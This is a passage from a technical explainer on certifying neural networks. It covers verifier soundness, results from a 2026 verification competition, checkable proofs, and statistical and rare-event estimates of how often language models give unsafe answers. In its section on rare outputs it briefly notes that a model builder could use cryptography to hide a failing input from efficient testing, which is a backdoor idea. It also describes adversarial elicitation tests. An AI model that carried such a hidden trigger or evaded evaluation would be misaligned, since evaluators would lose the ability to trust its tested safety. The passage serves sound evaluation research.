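Verifiers themselves usually calculate in floating-point arithmetic, so their proofs can be wrong even for the real-number network. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say these checks increase confidence but don't guarantee soundness. Exact arithmetic would avoid the problem but is slow. Two general-purpose solvers, CVC4 and Z3, failed to solve any of eight simple ACAS Xu queries within four hours each, while Reluplex solved each in under two minutes. Katz and colleagues attribute the failures partly to exact arithmetic and partly to the solvers' lack of direct support for ReLUs.

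An attacker can exploit a verifier's rounding errors. Szász and colleagues also tried an attack that Zombori and colleagues published in 2021, and it misled three of the eight verifiers.

Verifiers also have ordinary programming errors. The table gives the 2026 competition's count of "incorrect results (or missing CE)" across 3,373 queries, where CE stands for counterexample.

| Tool | Count | Where most of them occurred |
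|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on text classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on text classifiers |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on text classifiers |
| SuperSimple | 14 | All on networks that encode 3-SAT formulas |
| ACT | 10 | Seven on altered images, three on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Both on image generators |
| CORA | 1 | A network that encodes a 3-SAT formula |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | *SoundnessBench* |

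The other five tools, including PyRAT and Vibecheck, had no penalties. The penalty counts don't measure how many proofs were false, because they also include violations reported without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer says a late bug made the tool's counterexamples invalid. The ACAS Xu results fit that explanation, since Agate had 46 penalties there and 47 of the properties are violated.

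False proofs can also go uncounted. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one, but it usually loses nothing for a false proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimization, and reports that a property holds if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition nevertheless listed 204 of them as verified, including 115 for ACAS Xu. SobolBox did not prove those 115 properties, but its answers are almost certainly right because three other tools did prove them.

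The vision-transformer results are harder to judge. ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties in the benchmark and received the top score. α,β-CROWN came second with 123. No tool found a counterexample, so no tool lost points. But the benchmark's creators had removed properties for which a gradient search found a violation, and they warn that the remaining ones may not expose unsound verifiers. Marabou's false proofs went unnoticed on the same benchmark in 2023. ACT's additional proofs may be correct, but the competition gives little reason to rely on the ones that no other tool confirmed.

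Networks with known answers are a better test. The person who builds a network from a 3-SAT formula knows whether the formula has a solution, and can therefore spot a wrong answer even if every tool gives it. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using these answers in future scoring. However, these networks only test the kinds of layers they contain, so a verifier could get all of them right and still mishandle an average-pooling layer, as in the auto_LiRPA bug from the section on random testing.

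Comparing verifiers also helps. For the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck all reached the same result. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and call it "vibe-coded". It came second overall and had no incorrect results. But agreement among verifiers doesn't explain why a property holds, and anyone who needs to know why has to examine the proof.

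### Proofs that a small program can check

The c = 10 network shows how a checkable proof, the stricter kind of certificate mentioned in the first section, works. Write s for the sum of the five inputs, and suppose that some input violates the property, so that the output is 0 or less. The proof splits on the ReLU:

- If the ReLU is off, the output is 1. This contradicts the assumption.
- If it is on, the assumption says that 50.5 − 10s ≤ 0. Each input is at most 1, so 10s ≤ 50. Adding these two inequalities gives 50.5 ≤ 50, which is false.

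The verifier has to find the right split and the right multiple of each inequality. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover everything, add up the inequalities and confirm that the result is false. It can use exact fractions, so rounding or bugs in the verifier's search don't affect the check. With c = 40, the same addition gives 199 ≤ 200, which is true, so the checker rejects the proof.

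Proofs for larger networks have many such cases. Reluplex made 548,496 splits to prove property 6 of ACAS Xu, so a written proof could have about half a million cases. Checking them all takes time, but the checker can stay small enough for people to review thoroughly.

Katz and colleagues named externally checkable proofs as a goal in 2017. Ladner and colleagues report that research on them is growing, but requiring them in the competition remains a longer-term goal.

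A checked proof can still be about the wrong problem. If someone enters 0.9 instead of 1 as the highest reading, the c = 40 network gets a valid proof, because the inputs then add up to at most 4.5. The checker can't verify that the entered range matches what the real sensors produce. It also doesn't cover rounding in the deployed program unless the proof includes it.

### A checklist for reading a certificate

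The last column applies each question to the 2026 results for ACAS Xu.

| Item | Question | ACAS Xu in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Which inputs does the proof cover, and can the system receive others? | It covers only the regions named in the ten properties |
| Property | Does it rule out the failure that matters, including one that develops over several decisions? | No, because it concerns one piece of advice at a time and collisions remain possible |
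| Arithmetic | Does the proof cover the precision and order of operations of the deployed program? | The competition did not require this |
| Tool | What supports the verifier's answer? | Three tools agree, but no separate program checked the proofs |
| Unproved remainder | Which cases failed or timed out, and what will the system do in them? | There are no timeouts, but someone has to assess the 47 violations |

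If one of these entries is missing, the reader should assume the certificate doesn't cover it. For the c = 10 network, a full statement would be: "For all five readings from 0 to 1, the output is at least 0.5 in real arithmetic and at least 0.4999 in 32-bit arithmetic, whatever the order of addition. The proof has two cases, both checked by hand, and no input is left out."

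## Models whose input domain cannot be covered

Nobody can certify a large image or language model on every possible input, because the domain is too big to cover with tests or proved regions. Evaluators can still prove claims about the inputs near one example and estimate how often a model fails on prompts sampled by a stated method. How useful such a claim is depends on the assumption that connects it to the model's actual use.

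### How many prompts there are

GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that this allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of only ten tokens. Running them all at a billion prompts a second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰¹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two of text.

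Dividing the input space into a grid makes the problem worse. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. If each list has 512 numbers, as in some very small models, a ten-token prompt has 5,120 coordinates. Halving each coordinate's range once gives about 10¹⁵⁴¹ cells, far more than the number of possible ten-token prompts.

Branch and bound can in principle settle many prompts at once, by fixing the first few tokens and calculating limits on the output that hold for every continuation. But if the limits become tight enough only after five of the ten tokens are fixed, there are 3 × 10²³ pieces to check. Tight limits are also hard to get for transformers, the usual design for language models, because their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input. Ladner and colleagues describe a vision transformer benchmark whose creators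 cut the networks to two and three layers because larger ones are so hard to verify. Each problem covers only the images whose pixel values are all within 1/255 of those in a given image.

Language models normally assign every token in the vocabulary a positive probability and sample from that distribution. Unless the software always picks the most likely token or blocks unlikely ones, the claim "the model never produces this sentence" is therefore false for practically every prompt, and a useful requirement has to limit the sentence's probability.

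### What a proof around one image covers

A local certificate for an image classifier usually covers every image whose pixel values are all within a small distance of a given image's values. For a color image of 32 × 32 pixels and a distance of 2/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to five levels. The certificate then covers up to about 10²¹⁴⁷ images, too many for testing to establish as much about them as one proof does.

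There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of this size, and even 10,000 such boxes contain at most about one in 10⁵²⁴⁷ of them. This fraction exaggerates the gap, because most of the images outside the boxes are meaningless noise. But a new photograph of the same cat from a slightly different angle will almost certainly lie outside every box.

Developers often report the percentage of test images that have a proof. For one classifier in the competition's certified-training benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved that 66.04% of 10,000 test images keep the correct label within a distance of 2/255. If the images in use come from the same distribution, about 65% to 67% of them would also have such a proof, with 95% confidence. The proofs are certain, but the estimate for new images is statistical. Accuracy falls when a network is trained for larger boxes. The first network labels 83.54% of test images correctly,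 while a network of the same design trained for a distance of 8/255 labels 57.19% correctly and has proofs for 35.49%.

Some benchmarks replace arbitrary pixel changes with changes that could happen in the world. MetaRoom covers the images a camera could take as it moves or turns slightly in a room. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of MetaRoom's 100 problems, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimeter. Another benchmark uses a generative network to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the task is to determine whether a classifier labels all of them correctly. Six tools settled all 72 problems, proving 64 of them. Those proofs apply to a real slanted digit only if the generative network can reproduce it.

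### Boxes around sentences

There is no small change to a word that corresponds to making a pixel slightly brighter. The safeNLP benchmark therefore draws its boxes around embeddings of whole sentences. Its sentences come from two collections, one about people asking whether they are talking to a robot and one about medical questions to chatbots. The benchmark's creators made each box as follows:

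1. Take a sentence from the positive class, such as a question about whether the chatbot is human.
2. Produce variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words, and by having a language model rephrase the sentence.
3. Turn every variant into a list of 30 numbers, using an embedding model called Sentence-BERT.
4. Take the smallest box that contains all these points.

The verifier has to prove that a small classifier with 128 ReLUs labels every point in the box as positive. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 boxes within the 20-second limit per box. They proved the property for 418 and found counterexamples in the other 662.

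A counterexample in the box may not be the embedding of any sentence. Only finitely many sentences exist up to any given length, so their embeddings are isolated points, and almost every point in the box corresponds to no sentence. The box also combines extreme values from different variants. Suppose five variants had embeddings in [0,1]⁵, each with a different coordinate at 1 and the other four at 0. The smallest box around them is the entire domain of the example network, including the corner (1,1,1,1,1), where the c = 40 network fails. Yet the network returns 1 for all five variants, because each one's coordinates sum to only 1.

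The 418 proofs cover every variant used to build those boxes, but not a phrasing that nobody generated, because its embedding may lie outside them. The proofs also don't cover Sentence-BERT. If it places an unrelated sentence inside a proved box, the classifier is certain to label that sentence as positive too.

The benchmark's creators suggest using verified classifiers to filter the inputs to a larger language system. A proof about the filter would establish limits on which inputs get through, but not on how the larger system answers them.

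### Which counterexamples are genuine

Similar doubts arise with images, where people can at least look at the counterexample. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, show a handwritten 0 that α,β-CROWN altered until the network classified it as a 6. The altered digit looks like a 6, so they don't count this as an error.

To measure how often this happens, they used other classifiers to label the images, nine for handwritten digits and 13 for small photographs. They considered a label acceptable for an image if about 30% of these classifiers gave it. They counted a counterexample as a false alarm if the network's label was acceptable for the altered image. In the first setting for each type of image, 48 of 695 counterexamples for digits (6.9%) and 12 of 615 for photographs (1.95%) were false alarms.

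The researchers then checked these verdicts by eye. For the digits, they overturned 13 of the 48 false alarms and decided that 44 of the other 647 counterexamples were false alarms too. That makes 79 false alarms among 695 counterexamples, or 11.4%, although the paper gives 12.86%. For photographs, the corrected share of false alarms is 5.7%.

A looser requirement lets the network give an altered image any label that the judges accept for the original. Over all the experiments with digits, this raised the number of proofs from 1,572 to 1,682. Most violations remain under the looser requirement, so the stricter one is a reasonable default for images. The looser one also risks accepting a wrong label, because the judges are themselves networks and can share a mistake.

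The question is harder to answer for safeNLP because nobody can tell the correct label from a list of 30 numbers. The 662 refuted boxes therefore don't show how many actual sentences the classifier gets wrong. To find out, a tester would have to search for sentences whose embeddings are also counterexamples.

### Statistical certificates for a stated set of prompts

An evaluator who cannot cover the prompts can choose a probability distribution over them and certify how often the model fails on prompts drawn from it. *Lumos* (2025) gives the example of a model whose answers are safe with probability at least 0.99 when prompts come from a distribution designed to elicit harm. The evaluator draws prompts independently, counts the safe answers, and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a probability.

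If the evaluator needs only a lower limit, 299 safe answers out of 299 are enough to support the claim in the example at 95% confidence. This is the 3/n bound again. The evaluator needs 473 prompts to allow for one unsafe answer and 628 to allow for two.

This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary, so it works for any model that can be run. But the certificate covers only prompts drawn from the chosen distribution, not other prompts an attacker might write. It also assumes that the person or program judging the answers can recognize an unsafe one.

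Sampling one answer to each prompt can miss an unsafe answer that the model gives only occasionally. *BEAVER* (2025) therefore calculates guaranteed limits on the probability of an unsafe answer to each sampled prompt. It can do this because a language model calculates the probability of each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer. If the unsafe answers examined so far have a total probability of 0.2 and the safe ones 0.7, the probability of an unsafe answer to that prompt is between 0.2 and 0.3.

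In one experiment, *BEAVER* combined these limits with a random sample of 300 prompts for each task. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in a privacy task were risky for each of five models. Prompts counted as not risky when the method couldn't decide, so the true share may be higher. The result is therefore evidence that the models are unsafe on this distribution. To support a claim of safety, an evaluator would have to count every undecided prompt as risky.

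### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Testing a model on a few hundred prompts gives little information about a failure that occurs once in a hundred million. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how to estimate the probability of such a failure without waiting for it to occur by chance. One of their approaches, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that makes the failure more common, then corrects the estimate for that change.

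On the c = 40 network, a tester could draw all five readings from the range 0.975 to 1. About one test in 120 then fails, so 12,000 tests produce around 100 failures. This samples the small cube about 100 million (0.025⁻⁵) times as densely as uniform sampling would. Dividing the observed failure rate by that factor gives about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹, the correct volume of the failure set, with a typical error of 10%. Uniform sampling needs 37 billion tests to have a 95% chance of finding even one failure.

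This works because the cube contains every failure. If the tester drew the readings between 0.95 and 0.97 instead, no test would fail and the estimate would be 0. If the network also failed somewhere outside the cube, the estimate would be too low, and the tester could not tell from the results.

Wu and Hilton tested their methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew each input token independently, for instance from the words of Spanish text, and asked how often the model's top choice for the next token would be a particular token. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They then chose target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

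The two best methods were forms of importance sampling that use gradients to find tokens that make the target more likely. The one that treats each position separately did better on the smallest models, while the one that accounts for combinations of tokens did better on the larger ones.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find a failing input. Its better version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's internal values just before the output for random inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. This assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. QLD was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain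 sampling.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because finding a failing input can be infeasible. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen result, but one can estimate the probability of that result by treating the function as random. Someone building a model can use this kind of cryptography to deliberately hide a failing input from any efficient testing.

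The experiments are still far from ordinary use. Tokens in real text aren't drawn independently, and Wu and Hilton point out that a single harmful token would be easy to filter out. The failures that matter usually develop over a long answer or a series of actions.

### Newer estimators and their errors

Importance sampling often estimated a probability of exactly 0 in these experiments. Wu and Hilton's score is infinite at 0, so they adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has those probabilities in practice. They propose a score that stays finite at 0 and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

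The choice of score can change which method scores best. Under Wu and Hilton's score, an estimate ten times too low is penalized 6.7 points, and one ten times too high is penalized 1.4. QLD tends to overestimate, so it can do well under scores like this. Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches the rare event in stages. For example, it estimates a probability of one in a billion as the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. It beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models when errors in both directions counted about equally. The method relies on a fitted distribution of the model's internal values, and any mismatch with the true distribution biases the result.

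Yang and colleagues study a different source of rare failures, the model's random choice of tokens. They keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model produces a given kind of output. Their method changes the model's weights to make that kind of output more common and samples from the changed model. It then multiplies each sampled output's contribution to the estimate by the output's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the changed one. This ratio can vary enormously between long outputs, so a few samples can dominate the estimate. If the two models differ by 10% in the probability of each of 100 tokens, the ratio can reach almost 14,000.

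They tested more than 300 events, with probabilities down to one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the setting where they could best check results, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of the estimates for these events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. This accuracy is enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not from one in 100 million.

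Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of training a second one. They repeatedly shift their sampling to the unfinished outputs that, judging by the model's internal values, seem most likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, including with large current models.

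### Forecasting from a small evaluation

These estimators require the evaluator to specify the rare output and a prompt or distribution of prompts. A developer may instead want to know what will happen when the number of users grows a thousandfold. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) assigns each test query an elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behavior. A query that has produced only refusals so far may still have an elicitation probability of one in 1,000.

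The forecast uses only the ten riskiest queries in the test. For a query with elicitation probability p, the method calculates −ln p, which is large when the behavior is unlikely. It assumes that this value for the riskiest query falls by the same factor whenever the number of queries increases tenfold. For example, if the riskiest of 100 queries has p = 0.0001 and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = 0.001, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is then −ln p = 6.9 × 0.75² = 3.9, or p = 0.02.

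Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of the riskiest query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries.

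Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. This takes little compute, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword, forecasts of when the riskiest query would exceed a probability of 0.5 were correct in 75% of cases.

The total risk can be high even if no single query is especially risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.00003 probability of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 95%.

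All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who adapt to the model's refusals break that assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not study them. They also did not check forecasts beyond about 1,000 times the number of test queries, although services may receive billions of queries a day. The extrapolation would also miss a failure that depends on a rare phrase absent from the test, much as samples of the c = 40 network usually miss the inputs that switch on its ReLU.

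### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a network's internal parts produce its output. With such an explanation, a few checks can sometimes replace testing a huge number of cases. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this on one-layer transformers trained to return the largest number in a short list.

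Testing a model on every list of four numbers from 0 to 99 would take 100 million runs. Suppose researchers find that the model gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. They can then check, for each of the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers, how much more attention the model gives to the larger one. For each possible largest number, they can also check that the copying still works when the other numbers interfere as much as those differences in attention allow. Together, these checks prove a lower limit on the model's accuracy over all 100 million lists. The limit is still valid if the explanation is wrong, but it will be low.

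Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that better understanding of a model makes proofs about it shorter. The main obstacle was the many small effects inside the model that no explanation accounts for. A proof must cover the worst case for each of these effects, and the worst-case errors add up. They suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, but the result would no longer be a proof.

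*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to judge any explanation of a model's mechanism, and cites later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Judging explanations may be the method's best use for now. Gross and colleagues worked with a toy task and models that lack several standard parts of a language model, so their results don't offer a practical way to certify a large language model.

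### What an evaluator can truthfully write

The table gives example statements for a report on a large model. Some of the numbers come from the results above, and the others are illustrative.

| Evidence | Statement it supports |
|---|---|
| Proofs around test images | "For at least 6,604 of 10,000 test images, the label stays correct if no pixel value changes by more than 2/255." |
| Proofs around sentence embeddings | "For at least 418 of 1,080 sentences, the classifier gives the right label to every variant we generated." |
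| 300 passed tests on random prompts | "With 95% confidence, the model fails on at most 1% of prompts drawn by the attached procedure." |
| Importance sampling for one prompt | "For this prompt, we estimate the probability of the listed outputs at 2 × 10⁻⁸. In trials with known answers, such estimates were usually within a factor of 16." |
| A forecast from 1,000 queries | "If future queries resemble those tested, we expect the riskiest of 100,000 to produce the behavior about 2% of the time." |
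| An unsuccessful directed search | "We found no failure with this search method, these starting prompts and this amount of computation." |

Each statement about a language model should also specify the exact version of the model, the instructions the operator adds to every prompt, and the rule for picking tokens, because changing any of these can change how often the model fails.

None of this evidence supports the claim that the model never does a particular thing. If users need such a guarantee, the software around the model may be able to provide it. Suppose a model can act only by sending commands to a small program that runs the ten commands on a fixed list and rejects everything else. An engineer can prove that the program rejects all other commands without knowing anything about the model. The report can then state that no command outside the list will run, whatever the model outputs.
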